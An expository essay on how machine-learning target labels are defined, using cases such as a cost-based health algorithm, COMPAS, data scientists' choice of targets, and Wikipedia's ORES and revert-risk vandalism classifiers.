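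Measurement theorists also divide errors into random ones, which make a measurement unreliable, and systematic ones, which make it invalid. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), a paper about using language models as judges, summarises the distinction this way. The two divisions do not quite match. If labellers all misread a sound rule in the same way, their error is systematic, but the mistake is in how they apply the rule, and better training would fix it.

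Unreliable results can be a clue that the definition is wrong. Many American school districts rate teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. One New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 in one year and 96 the next. His teaching can hardly have changed that much, so Jacobs and Wallach take the jump as a sign that the scores measured something other than effectiveness. Consistent results are much weaker evidence that the definition is right, since anyone who checked the reply-time records would get the same answer every time.

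People can also disagree about the construct while appearing to argue about how to measure it. COMPAS is a program that American courts have used to score defendants' risk of reoffending. Its critics showed that it wrongly scored Black defendants as high risk more often than White defendants. The company that made it replied that defendants scored as high risk reoffended at the same rate in both groups. When the groups' overall rates of reoffending differ, a system like COMPAS cannot be fair in both senses. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the two sides held different ideas of fairness, and that choosing between those ideas is a question of values. Similarly, if the manager and the engineer both want to measure harm, they can test which labelling rule captures it better, but if one wants to measure harm and the other the customer's wishes, evidence about the messages cannot settle their disagreement.

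### Health spending as a proxy for medical need

An American health-care algorithm shows how much damage a bad definition can do when everything else works well. Hospitals run care management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to decide which patients to consider. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year.

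Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital. They had its scores for 2013 to 2015 and the medical and insurance records of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who decided whether to enrol them.

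The hospital wanted to find the patients who would benefit most from the programme. Benefit is the difference between how a patient fares with the programme and how the same patient would fare without it, and nobody can observe both. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. The manufacturer in turn used a patient's total medical spending in the coming year to measure need. The label was a dollar amount, which the algorithm predicted from the previous year's insurance claims without using race as an input.

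At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

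Yet the algorithm predicted its label, cost, accurately for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A model builder who checked the predictions for each race against held-out cost labels would have found almost nothing wrong.

The two results are consistent because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Their care cost $1,801 less per year when the number of chronic conditions was held constant. They had fewer operations and specialist visits and more emergency care and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to discrimination, distrust, and obstacles that fall more heavily on poor people, such as transport, work and child care. In one randomised trial they cite, Black patients accepted more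 preventive care when their doctor was Black.

Suppose a hospital spends $2,000 a year per chronic condition on one group of patients and $1,600 on another, and the programme takes anyone expected to cost at least $8,000. Patients in the first group qualify with four conditions, but those in the second need five. Predicting cost more accurately would not help, because it would only make the programme apply this difference more exactly.

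The researchers simulated a fairer selection to estimate how many patients the gap affected. They replaced White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also tested the label directly by training three new algorithms on the same hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. They then looked at the patients each algorithm placed at or above the 97th percentile.

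| Label used in training | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The cost and illness algorithms were each best at finding what they were trained to predict, but the differences were modest. The Black share of the top group was nearly twice as high with the illness algorithm, but still well below the simulation's 46.5%, partly because the simulation used patients' actual conditions, whereas a real algorithm has to predict them from the previous year's claims.

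Doctors corrected little of the gap. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing patients at random within each band of scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health in each band would have made it 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients, and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Because the inputs and the training method stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the original label caused most of the gap.

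A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. It comes from diagnoses, and people who seldom see a doctor receive fewer of them, so the count may well understate illness among Black patients. Part of the programme's purpose was to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice of cost as the label reasonable. Cost was a defensible label for a hospital that cared only about its budget but a poor one for a hospital that wanted to find the sickest patients, and only the hospital could say which it wanted.

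### How data scientists choose a target variable

Data scientists often have to use whatever data their organisation has already recorded, whereas textbook accounts of measurement start with a construct and then collect data to suit it. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, about how they work with existing data. "Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making things out of the materials at hand. Each participant described a past project and then worked through an invented one, such as predicting which students were academically at risk. In the invented project, they chose among several recorded outcomes, saw how well models could predict each one, and could then reconsider.

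The participants weighed validity (whether the target measured what they intended) against how well a model could predict the target, how simple it was to explain and maintain, how few extra resources it needed, and whether it would still work at another school or hospital. They were much more willing to compromise on validity than on prediction. One participant would proceed only if a model reached an AUC of 0.7. (The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Guerdan and colleagues suggest that participants set a firm threshold for prediction because a single number can express it, whereas judging validity takes several kinds of evidence.

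When a target gave poor results, some participants replaced it. One, who was trying to predict complications of diabetes, began with a cardiovascular outcome. It proved hard to predict, so the participant switched to a measure of kidney function closely related to the biomarkers already used as inputs. The predictions presumably improved in part because the inputs and the label now overlapped. The participant would have worried more about this overlap if the model had been for clinical use, but the project was meant only to demonstrate a new method.

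Others combined several records into one target. A participant who wanted to measure students' "academic work ethic" predicted their grades from their standardised test scores and treated the difference as work ethic:

$$\text{work ethic} = \text{actual grades} - \text{grades predicted from test scores}$$

Some evidence supported this measure. Students with low values were more willing to copy homework in a class that the participant taught, and the values also matched who stayed on and graduated. But the measure also includes the effect of other things that can lower grades, such as illness or an evening job, which can also make a student drop out. Another participant built a combined measure of student engagement and then gave it up. Software engineers and product managers distrusted it whenever it contradicted what they believed about a new feature, and they found a single "hard" outcome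 easier to accept.

A shortage of data sometimes led to better ideas. One participant, who worked on an online mathematics tutor, wanted to know whether rewritten lessons helped weak readers. The participant's team had reading-test scores from only a small fraction of schools, and more testing would have taken time from lessons. They instead trained a model to estimate reading ability from how students handled an early lesson. This proxy was more trustworthy than most because the team checked it against the test scores they did have, which were a better measure. A participant in animal health improved the definition of a disease by revising it with vets 20 to 30 times, stopping when about 10% of cases were still wrong.

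The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks, and people may remember their past decisions as more orderly than they were. The interviews show that these compromises happen, but not how often. Some researchers propose that data scientists fix the target before training any model, so that they don't drift towards whatever is easiest to predict. Guerdan and colleagues object that this would also prevent discoveries like the early reading lesson. They would rather have teams set a minimum standard for each criterion, including validity, at the start and abandon the project if no target meets every standard. This seems better, provided the requester helps set the validity standard, since the model builder has more to gain from a good score.

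### Higher accuracy on an easier definition

The Mars terrain map from Högberg and colleagues, where accuracy rose from 74% with 14 terrain types to 92% with 5, shows how much a new set of labels can make a classifier look better. If each coarse type is a group of the finer ones, accuracy can rise without any new training, because correct pixels stay correct and confusions between types in the same group no longer count as errors. Suppose a classifier gets 74 pixels in 100 right, and 18 of its 26 errors are confusions within a group. The same predictions would be 92% right when scored on the coarse types, and 100% right if all 14 types were merged into one.

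The real team trained a second classifier, so part of its gain may have had other causes. Even so, the 74% and 92% scores are for different sets of types, and comparing them can't show which set is better. If one of the coarse types combined firm ground with sand that could trap a wheel, planners using the 92% map could lose the rover. A fairer test would convert both maps to the categories the mission planners need, such as "safe to land" and "not safe to land", and compare them on those. The 14-type map has an advantage here because planners can merge its types later but can't recover the finer types from the 5-type map.

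The compiler of the mushroom dataset lost information in this way by labelling mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous. This does a forager no harm, but for a chemist searching for toxins, some of the "poisonous" labels are guesses. A classifier that matched every label could still be wrong about which mushrooms contain poison, and nobody could tell how wrong from the dataset alone. If the compiler had kept "unknown" as a third class, the forager could have merged it with "poisonous" and the chemist could have left it out.

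Model builders can also make a problem easier without noticing. Högberg and colleagues cite work on public collections of MRI scans, where undocumented processing had made the task artificially easy. Performance fell by 47% when researchers applied a model to newly collected scans.

### "Every ground truth is constructed"

Högberg and colleagues argue from cases like these that every ground truth is one of many possible ones. Before any labels exist, people have decided what to observe, when and where, which features to record, what the categories are and who assigns them. Different decisions would have produced different labels for the same task. A classifier's reliability therefore holds only for the circumstances in which people made it. Högberg and colleagues want dataset builders to document these decisions and, where possible, to make more than one ground truth for a task and compare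 the results.

Much of this builds on work by the sociologist Florian Jaton, who spent two years in a European computer science laboratory. His paper *We get the algorithms of our ground truths* (Jaton, 2017) follows a group working on saliency detection, the task of finding the part of a picture that attracts attention. In 1998, researchers in the field complained that they had no objective test for their programs because observers disagreed about what stood out. In 2007, another team solved this problem by redefining the task so that a program had to find the one object that attracts attention first. The team went through 130,099 images and selected 20,840 that seemed to contain only one such object. Three people drew a rectangle around the object in each image, and the team kept about 13,000 images on which the rectangles largely agreed. Nine more people then drew rectangles on 5,000 of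 these, and the team used the average of their rectangles as the correct answer.

After that, researchers could measure progress on saliency, but only for pictures about which people already agreed. The team had removed the crowded and ambiguous pictures, so the scores didn't measure how well programs find what attracts attention in an ordinary photograph. Jaton contrasts two views of algorithms. In the usual view, the problem is given and the algorithm solves it. In the other, which describes supervised learning well, people first design the answers and the algorithm then retrieves them.

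In a later essay, *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions* (2024), Jaton goes further and writes that because people construct ground truths deliberately, both the datasets and the algorithms based on them are "limited and arbitrary". Deliberate construction does imply that they are limited, but not that they are arbitrary. People also construct thermometers deliberately, and had to choose a scale and a zero point, but a thermometer can still give a wrong reading, such as 20 degrees in boiling water.

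### Labels that answer to facts

A realist would reply that facts determine whether some labels are correct, regardless of who chose the categories. If a biopsy finds cancer in a tissue sample, the patient has cancer, and a radiologist who labelled the scan "healthy" was wrong. A bank that labels loans by whether the borrower repaid them can learn the correct labels by waiting to see which loans are repaid.

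Högberg and colleagues consider a version of this objection, that datasets are simply the best available representation of natural facts. They reply that other choices would have led to a different ground truth, and that experts are not neutral sensors, because medical experts disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier readings. Neither reply defeats the realist. If two radiologists disagree about whether a patient has a tumour, one of them is wrong, because the patient either has one or does not. The paper's own examples rely on facts of this sort. In discussing the catalogue of fresh craters on Mars, Högberg and colleagues say that some "genuinely fresh" impacts probably ended up with the label "not fresh", which is only possible if a crater can be fresh regardless of its label. They also cite a benchmark for predicting which fragments of a tumour the immune system might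 attack, the subject of Jaton (2023), in *Groundwork for AI*. Researchers doubted its accuracy but kept using it because no other working benchmark existed. Their doubts only make sense if there are facts that the benchmark could get wrong.

A factual label can still be the wrong one. COMPAS defines reoffending as being arrested within two years, which is a matter of record, but some arrests are mistaken and many crimes lead to no arrest. A participant in Guerdan and colleagues' study had to abandon a project to find patients at risk of coeliac disease among everyone who attended a general clinic. The label was a medical test result, and an early model predicted it well. But doctors had ordered the test only for patients who already looked ill, so the labels gave no information about the people the model was meant to help.

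Later events are also weak labels because people may act to prevent them. If the support team rushes to the clinic with the broken fridge and saves the vaccines, the records will show no harm. An engineer who labelled messages by their outcome would mark the clinic's message "not urgent", and the classifier would learn to ignore the emergencies that staff had handled well.

Calling ground truths "constructed" can mean two things. The first is that people made choices in producing every ground truth. The evidence for this is overwhelming, and it applies to biopsies too, since somebody decided where to put the needle and how abnormal a cell must look to count as cancer. The second is that no choice is more correct than another. The health-care study is good evidence against this. Obermeyer and colleagues could show that cost was a bad measure of need because blood pressure and blood sugar do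 not depend on which label a manufacturer picks. Högberg and colleagues do not make the second claim outright, and their hope for "better, sharper" ground truths makes sense only if it is false. But they also describe the making of ground truths as subjective, which makes it easy to confuse the two claims.

How far facts can settle a label depends on the construct it is meant to measure. The abstract of *Ground Truthing in the European Health Data Space*, by the lawyer and philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt, describes ground truth as a stand-in for whatever people consider to be the case "or should be the case". A tumour label concerns what is the case, while a label for offensive comments also depends on what people think should be allowed, and there may be no fact beyond their judgements to check it against. Many labels depend on both facts and judgements, including "urgent" when it is defined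 by harm. Whether the stock in a broken freezer will thaw by morning is a matter of fact, but the manager and the engineer must decide whether lost sales count as harm, and a different company could reasonably decide otherwise.

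## How did Wikipedia's editors and engineers agree on what a label should mean?

Wikipedia's volunteers and engineers faced a similar decision when they set out to build a classifier for "damaging" edits. Anyone can edit the encyclopedia, and changes to the English edition appear at once, so volunteers called patrollers read recent edits and undo, or "revert", the bad ones. Each language edition has its own editors and standards. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that owns the servers, leaves almost all decisions about content to each edition's volunteers, so its engineers could not decide alone what counted as damage.

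The classifiers ran on ORES, a service that offered 110 classifiers for 44 languages when Halfaker and Geiger described it in 2020. Halfaker had led the team that built ORES, and Geiger had observed the team and contributed some of the ideas.

### Why patrollers wanted classifiers

People make about 290,000 edits a day across all the Wikipedias. Even at ten edits a minute, which is fast, a patroller would need 483 hours to check one day's edits. A reasonably good classifier can set aside 90% of them and still keep almost all of the most blatant vandalism among the edits left to check, which cuts the work to about 48 hours.

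In the 15 years before ORES, only three projects had run such a classifier live for a whole language edition, and all three started with the English edition. Almost all the early tools served volunteers who wanted to remove bad edits as quickly as possible. They did this well, but they also sent standard warning messages to newcomers who had made honest mistakes. Halfaker and Geiger cite research that links this impersonal treatment to a steady decline in the number of editors. A classifier that could not distinguish vandals from confused beginners might have made the problem worse.

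### From a request to a classifier

An editor who wanted a classifier opened a ticket on the Foundation's public task tracker. The ticket template for article quality included questions such as "How do Wikipedians label articles by their quality level?" Editors could answer these without knowing machine learning, because the questions were about the community's own habits. The engineers asked more questions, judged whether the project was feasible, and worked out with the requester what the classifier should predict. They turned down several requests for a plagiarism detector, which would have needed a nearly complete database of copyrighted text.

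The engineers next had to find labels. Editors of many Wikipedias already rate articles and record the rating in a template on the article's discussion page. The engineers could collect these ratings with a script but needed help interpreting them. The English edition has seven quality levels, the Italian five and the Tamil three. Two editions with the same scale may apply it differently, and the meaning of a level can change over the years. Halfaker and Geiger's team often misread how editors had once used a template, and corrected the script after talking to people who knew its history.

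Where no usable trace existed, the requester and the engineers organised a labelling campaign using Wiki Labels, a tool that runs inside Wikipedia. For each campaign, they chose which items to sample, what to show the labellers (a single edit, a sentence or a whole page, for example), and what to ask on the form. The requester then recruited labellers from the same wiki, who each took a batch. Wiki Labels hid the editor's name so that labellers would judge the edit and not its author, but they could still be prejudiced about its subject.

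Campaigns took a lot of work, but Halfaker and Geiger found that preparing one often made requesters specify what they wanted to predict. They are referring to this negotiation when they write of the "meaning to be modeled". Their citation for the phrase is *The Meaning and Measurement of Bias*, a one-page 2020 conference contribution by Abigail Jacobs, Su Lin Blodgett, Solon Barocas, Hal Daumé III and Hanna Wallach. Jacobs and Wallach also wrote *Measurement and Fairness*, so the phrase reflects the same concern about constructs and how people operationalise them.

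Once they had the labels, the engineers chose the inputs, often on the editors' advice, and trained the classifier. After each release or substantial change, they asked its users to report mistakes and made further revisions in response. The team never had more than three paid staff and three volunteers, and it usually worked on no more than two requests at a time.

### "Damaging" and "good-faith"

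The patrollers' first conversation with the engineers about a damage classifier showed that "damaging" covered two kinds of edits, which patrollers handled very differently. Some came from people who apparently only wanted to do harm, and patrollers called these vandalism. Others came from people who had made a mistake or misunderstood a rule. Patrollers thought that these people, many of them newcomers, were trying to help and needed a careful, constructive reply. Wikipedians already called such edits "good-faith", a term that has a more specific meaning among them than in ordinary English.

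The team therefore designed a form on which labellers could record the difference, and trained one classifier for damage and another for good faith. Three invented edits illustrate what the good-faith label adds.

| Edit | Damaging? | Good faith? | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces a biography with an insult | yes | no | revert and warn |
| Adds a newcomer's own unpublished theory | yes | yes | revert and explain the rule |
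| Corrects a date and cites a source | no | yes | keep |

If the form had included only the question about damage, the first two edits would have had the same label. A classifier could have matched every label and still been no help to a patroller who wanted to find the newcomer and explain the rule. A held-out test would not have revealed the problem either. Only somebody who knew what patrollers did after finding a bad edit could have noticed that a question was missing.

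Separate labels also meant that the original request could still be met. A patroller who wants to see all damage can ignore the good-faith score. One who wants to see only vandalism can look for edits with a high damage score and a low good-faith score, and a volunteer who welcomes newcomers can look for edits that score high on both. In 2016 the Foundation began work on adding both classifiers to Wikipedia's list of recent changes, as filters that editors could combine.

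### What the damage label yields in practice

The published counts for one version of the English damage classifier show how it performed on 19,445 edits.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "damaging" | 412 | 331 | 743 |
| Labelled "not damaging" | 713 | 17,989 | 18,702 |

The classifier caught 55% of the edits labelled "damaging". It also flagged 713 edits without that label, so nearly two in three of its flags were false alarms. Its accuracy was 94.6%, while a program that never flagged anything would have scored 96.2%. Because damage is so rare, accuracy is a poor measure of whether a damage classifier is useful. The statistics therefore also include recall, the share of damaging edits that the classifier catches, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct.

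Both depend on the threshold, the score above which the classifier flags an edit. Patrollers check each flagged edit before reverting it, so they can tolerate more false alarms if they miss less damage. In another example from Halfaker and Geiger, a threshold of about 0.3 catches 75% of damaging edits and spares patrollers from reviewing 88% of all edits, though only about 22% of the flagged edits are damaging. Programmers who built tools on ORES could request the threshold that met a condition they set, such as flagging the fewest edits while still catching 75% of the damaging ones.

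A program that reverts edits without a human check needs a much higher threshold than one that suggests edits for review. On Spanish Wikipedia, a volunteer wrote PatruBOT, which automatically reverted any edit with an ORES damage score above a certain value. The value was too low, and confused editors began asking the ORES team why ORES had scored their edits as damaging. Spanish editors collected examples of the bot's mistakes on a wiki page, agreed that it made too many, and had a volunteer administrator block it, so the Foundation did not need to intervene. A replacement, SeroBOT, started in 2018 with a higher threshold but the same definition of "damaging".

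### Quality labels in Portuguese and Basque

GoEThe, a Portuguese editor, heard about ORES at a Wikipedia conference and requested a classifier for article quality. Portuguese Wikipedia already had years of ratings. The engineers asked how editors, bots and templates had produced them, and concluded that people had applied a well-defined scale consistently. Two other volunteers helped. One of them, He7d3r, contributed a list of inflated words, such as *visionário* (visionary) and *brilhante* (brilliant), whose presence the classifier could use as evidence about quality.

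Basque Wikipedia, a much smaller community, had drafted a quality scale but never rated any articles with it. A Basque volunteer and the engineers used rough indicators such as article length to choose a sample likely to cover the whole scale. They loaded the sample into Wiki Labels with a form that matched the scale, and Basque editors labelled the articles.

After a year of use, the Basque editors noticed that the classifier seemed to give too much weight to category links, which file an article under headings such as "Rivers of Spain". They asked the engineers to retrain it without this input. The new version scored slightly lower on the formal tests, but editors said it matched their understanding of quality better.

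The editors preferred a classifier that agreed less well with the labels. A likely explanation is that carefully written articles in the sample also tended to have more category links. Counting the links would then improve the predictions on average, but it would also raise the score of a poor article that somebody had filed under many headings. Editors who used the classifier every day would notice such cases, even though the test set might contain too few of them to affect the result. Halfaker and Geiger do not report a blind comparison of the two versions, so the editors may have liked the change partly because they had asked for it. But the labels were only a record of these editors' judgements about quality, so if the editors' judgement conflicts with the test score, there is a good case for looking at the articles in question before trusting the score.

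### Sorting mistakes in Italian

Italian Wikipedia was among the first editions outside English to get damage classifiers. Rotpunkt, who had requested them for that edition, set up a page where patrollers could report false alarms. Within hours, they had begun to sort the reports under headings that described what the edits had in common.

One heading was for corrections to the verb "to have". In Italian, *ha* means "has". In most other editions, "ha" is laughter and a fairly good sign of a silly edit, so the engineers had put it in a list of informal words that all the damage classifiers used. As a result, the classifier flagged Italian editors' corrections to the verb as damage. The engineers removed "ha" from the Italian list, kept "hahaha", and released a version that made clearly fewer such mistakes.

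The fault was in the list, not the labels, and the classifier would have received misleading evidence even if labellers had marked every Italian verb correctly. One report of a wrongly flagged edit would not have shown the cause, but several reports about the same verb made it easy to find.

### Dutch objections and the right to say no

Two Dutch editors, Ciell and RonnieV, met the ORES team at an event and asked for an article quality classifier. Ciell then raised the idea in Dutch Wikipedia's main discussion space. The first responses were very negative. Editors argued that no algorithm could measure the aspects of quality they cared about, and that a classifier made for English Wikipedia would not suit their language or standards.

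The offer to use Dutch labels and the Dutch quality scale won some support, but the mood changed only when editors learned that they could make the classifier optional, without altering the site for everyone. They then approved a trial. Agreement about the label had addressed only part of their objection, because they also wanted to control how people would use the scores.

Halfaker and Geiger call this arrangement "decoupling", meaning that different people control different parts of the work. Editors helped decide what to predict and supplied the labels. Engineers trained the classifiers and had to approve each one before it ran. Anyone could then request scores and build something with them. By contrast, a single company developed the COMPAS risk scores for American courts from start to finish.

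Open access to the scores led to uses that the engineers had not foreseen. Sage Ross, who developed tools for students editing Wikipedia in class, used the article quality classifier to suggest improvements to their drafts. His program used ORES to predict how a draft's quality score would change if it had one more heading, image or citation, and recommended the change that raised the score most. This is an ingenious way to help beginners, but it uses the score to judge individual edits. Editors had rated whole articles, and the classifier had learned which features good articles tend to have. A higher predicted score does not necessarily mean that another citation would improve a particular draft.

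The evidence for this way of working comes mainly from the people who built the system. The named editors checked the accounts of their own cases, but nobody trained classifiers with and without the preparatory discussions to measure how much they helped. The volunteers were also self-selected, and Halfaker and Geiger acknowledge that handing decisions to them might reinforce some inequalities. An experienced patroller can join a discussion of what "damaging" means more easily than a newcomer whose edits the classifier will score. Even so, patrollers' knowledge of their own work led to two specific improvements, the good-faith label and the Italian correction.

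### Bias against anonymous editors

Soon after ORES started, editors complained that its damage classifiers were biased against anonymous editors, who contribute without an account. Biased labels were an obvious possible cause, but the team was also considering a different learning method and compared it with the one in use.

ORES let users change one input and see how the score changed. In an example from Halfaker and Geiger's paper, the same edit had a 6.1% probability of being damaging if its author was registered and 8.8% if its author was anonymous. The team also changed the inputs for a whole set of edits, so that every edit appeared to come from an anonymous or newly registered editor. The existing classifier, a linear support vector machine, then flagged nearly all of them. A classifier trained by gradient boosting could still separate damaging edits from the rest after the same change.

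The difference between the methods is a plausible explanation. A linear classifier adds a fixed amount to the score for each input, so being anonymous counts equally against every edit. Gradient boosting combines many small decision trees, which can take anonymity into account in some cases and ignore it in others. The new method reduced the bias without removing it, so the labels cannot have been the only cause, though they may have contributed.

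### Reverts as labels

Halfaker and Geiger distrusted reverts as labels for damaging edits, although using them would have saved the ORES team a great deal of labelling. Wikipedia's page histories contain hundreds of millions of reverts, and earlier damage classifiers had often treated them as ground truth. But many people had made those reverts with different assumptions in mind, and patrollers had often been needlessly hostile to newcomers and anonymous editors.

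A revert shows that someone undid an edit, but not why. The edit may have been vandalism, a beginner's mistake, or the losing side of an argument about politics. Some damage is also never reverted because nobody notices it.

In 2022 the Foundation's researchers nevertheless started work on a service to predict reverts. *Develop a ML-based service to predict reverts on Wikipedia(s)*, a ticket on Wikimedia Phabricator, the Foundation's task tracker, called for a single model for all Wikipedia languages. Another ticket, *CRS*, explains that separate models for each language were difficult to maintain and left out the smaller editions. The Foundation calls the new models "revert risk", which accurately describes what they predict.

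Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues (2023), in *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia*, trained one such model on 8.6 million edits in 47 languages from the first half of 2022 and tested it on about 1.1 million edits from the following week. One edit in their data added "So, people don't have to see your ugly face" to an article on balaclavas. Most people would agree that this edit should be reverted, but other reverted edits had nothing wrong with them. For example, if a vandal deletes a paragraph, a patroller restores it, and the vandal deletes it again, the patroller's repair becomes a reverted edit. The researchers therefore discarded any revert that the next edit had reverted. This filter addresses a common error in the labels, but it cannot separate vandalism from good-faith mistakes, because patrollers may revert both in the same way.

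The label also depends on how long one waits after an edit. In xcollazo (2026), *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, an analysis of the edit history of all Wikimedia projects, 55% of reverts came within 48 hours of the edit and 13% after more than a year. A model builder who waited two days would therefore label almost half of the eventually reverted edits "not reverted". Waiting longer adds reverts that may have little to do with damage, since an editor might restore an old version of a page for many reasons. The figures also include dictionaries and other projects where editing habits differ from Wikipedia's. Reverts save people from labelling edits by hand, but someone still has to decide what a revert means.

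### Was the new model better than ORES?

Trokhymovych and colleagues knew that damage classifiers had been unfair to anonymous editors, so they also trained versions on anonymous edits alone. If every training example comes from an anonymous editor, a classifier cannot learn to treat anonymity as a warning sign. They then compared several versions with ORES in the languages that ORES covered. The main measure was the AUC, with reverted edits as the positive cases. They also calculated a ratio:

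$$\text{flag ratio} = \frac{\text{share of anonymous edits flagged}}{\text{share of registered editors' edits flagged}}$$

| Classifier | AUC, all edits | AUC, anonymous edits | Flag ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule: flag every anonymous edit | 0.75 | 0.50 | |
| ORES | 0.84 | 0.70 | 20.02 |
| New model, trained on anonymous edits only | 0.79 | 0.80 | 2.06 |
| New model, trained on all edits, without information about the editor | 0.84 | 0.78 | 3.08 |
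| New model, trained on all edits, with information about the editor | 0.88 | 0.79 | 9.54 |

The researchers chose the last version because it did best overall and nearly as well on anonymous edits as the version trained on those alone. But at the default threshold of 0.5, it scored 4.5% lower than ORES on macro F1, which combines precision and recall and gives the two classes equal weight. The researchers discounted this result because it depends heavily on the threshold, which is reasonable because patrollers choose thresholds to suit their workload. At thresholds where each model caught 75% of reverted edits, 28% of the new model's flags were correct, compared with 22% for ORES.

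All of these scores count a prediction as correct if it matches whether somebody reverted the edit. According to Halfaker and Geiger, however, the ORES damage models learned from editors' answers to a question about damage. The comparison therefore counted ORES as wrong when it correctly flagged a damaging edit that nobody reverted, or correctly passed a harmless edit that editors reverted in a dispute. The new model had trained on reverts, which gave it an advantage in predicting them. The comparison is strong evidence that the new model predicts reverts better than ORES does, but much weaker evidence that it is better at finding damage.

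The fairness result depends on the same label. Reverts were 7.93 times as common among anonymous edits as among registered editors' edits, and Trokhymovych and colleagues treated this as the correct ratio for a model's flags. ORES had a ratio of 20.02, and their chosen model was much closer to 7.93. But some of those reverts may have been unfair. In the training data, editors reverted 28% of anonymous edits. Suppose they reverted 4% of registered editors' edits, exactly the damaging ones, for a ratio of 7. Suppose also that only 20% of anonymous edits were damaging, and that patrollers reverted those along with a tenth of the harmless ones. The true ratio of damage would then be 20 to 4, or 5. Measured against the revert ratio of 7, a classifier that flagged exactly the damaging edits would appear too lenient towards anonymous editors, and one that copied the patrollers' prejudice would appear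 perfectly fair.

Nobody can tell from reverts alone how much of the real gap has this cause, but labels from people who cannot see who made the edit, as in Wiki Labels, would help. The table also shows how much the new model gains from information about the editor. Without it, the model matched ORES's AUC of 0.84, with a flag ratio of about 3. Adding it raised the AUC to 0.88 and tripled the flag ratio. A community that wanted to keep its newcomers might well have preferred the less accurate version.

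### One rule for 150 Wikipedias

The Foundation's staff planned to offer revert risk alongside the ORES filters, starting with wikis that had no damage or good-faith classifiers. For this they used a related model whose inputs do not depend on language, so that it could run on any Wikipedia. The 2023 results do not apply directly to this related model.

The engineers first proposed a single threshold of 0.95 for every wiki because separate thresholds would be hard to maintain, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add revertrisk-language-agnostic to RecentChanges filters*. They later decided to calculate a threshold for each wiki so that the filter would flag 15% of the edits that nobody reverted. In 2025 they selected the first 20 wikis to get the filter themselves, mainly by number of edits and administrators, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Identify highest impact wikis to deploy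 recent changes revert risk language agnostic*. With ORES, the process had usually begun with an editor's request.

A larger project then aimed to add the filter to more than 150 other Wikipedias under the same 15% rule. Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request* lists the counts for each wiki, based on edits from August 2024 to September 2025. The percentages below follow from those counts.

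| Wikipedia | Threshold | Edits later reverted | Share of these that the filter flags | Share of flagged edits later reverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuanian | 0.35 | 4,914 | 97% | 23% |
| Basque | 0.45 | 3,022 | 87% | 14% |
| German | 0.56 | 135,169 | 80% | 18% |
| Urdu | 0.26 | 1,526 | 80% | 1% |
| Japanese | 0.78 | 55,274 | 56% | 9% |
| Malay | 0.94 | 8,896 | 30% | 14% |

The same rule produces very different filters. A patroller on the Lithuanian Wikipedia who checks every flagged edit will see almost all the edits that editors would later revert, but one on the Malay Wikipedia will miss 70% of them. Picking edits at random would catch 15%, so the Malay filter is only about twice as good as chance.

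On Urdu Wikipedia, editors reverted only about one flagged edit in a hundred. Either the edition has very little damage or its editors find very little of it. In the first case the filter wastes patrollers' time, but in the second many of the supposed false alarms may be damage that patrollers need to see. The revert counts fit both explanations because they measure only what patrollers did. Labels from Urdu editors on a few hundred edits would help decide between them.

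The staff finished calculating the thresholds, but they had no effect on a wiki until somebody switched on its filter. By December 2025 the staff had sorted the wikis into batches by monthly edits. The Wikimedia Phabricator ticket for the whole project, *WE 1.3.4 Roll out Revert Risk Filters to Wikis*, is open. So are the tickets *Enable revert risk filters for the third batch of wikis* and *Enable revert risk filters for the fourth batch of wikis*, whose latest dated entries are from early December 2025. Some filters may have gone live while their tickets stayed open, so it is unclear from these records how many wikis now have one.

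### Coverage or a locally agreed meaning?

The case for revert risk is strongest on the smallest Wikipedias. Of the 31 wikis in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Enable revert risk filters for the second batch of wikis*, 20 have fewer than ten active editors a month. The Shona edition has three, and receives about 1,070 edits a month. To match the number of labelled edits in the English damage statistics, each Shona editor would have to label nearly 6,500 edits, and the wiki would take about a year and a half to receive enough edits to label. An ORES team that could handle two requests at a time would have taken many years to reach 150 such communities, so without a revert-risk filter, most of them would realistically have had no filter.

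Reverts also partly reflect local standards. Basque editors decided which edits to revert on their wiki, and its threshold depends on those decisions. A filter that catches 87% of the edits they would revert, while leaving 83% of all edits unflagged, could save them a lot of work. A patroller still looks at each flagged edit, so a mistaken flag takes a little time and need not harm the edit's author.

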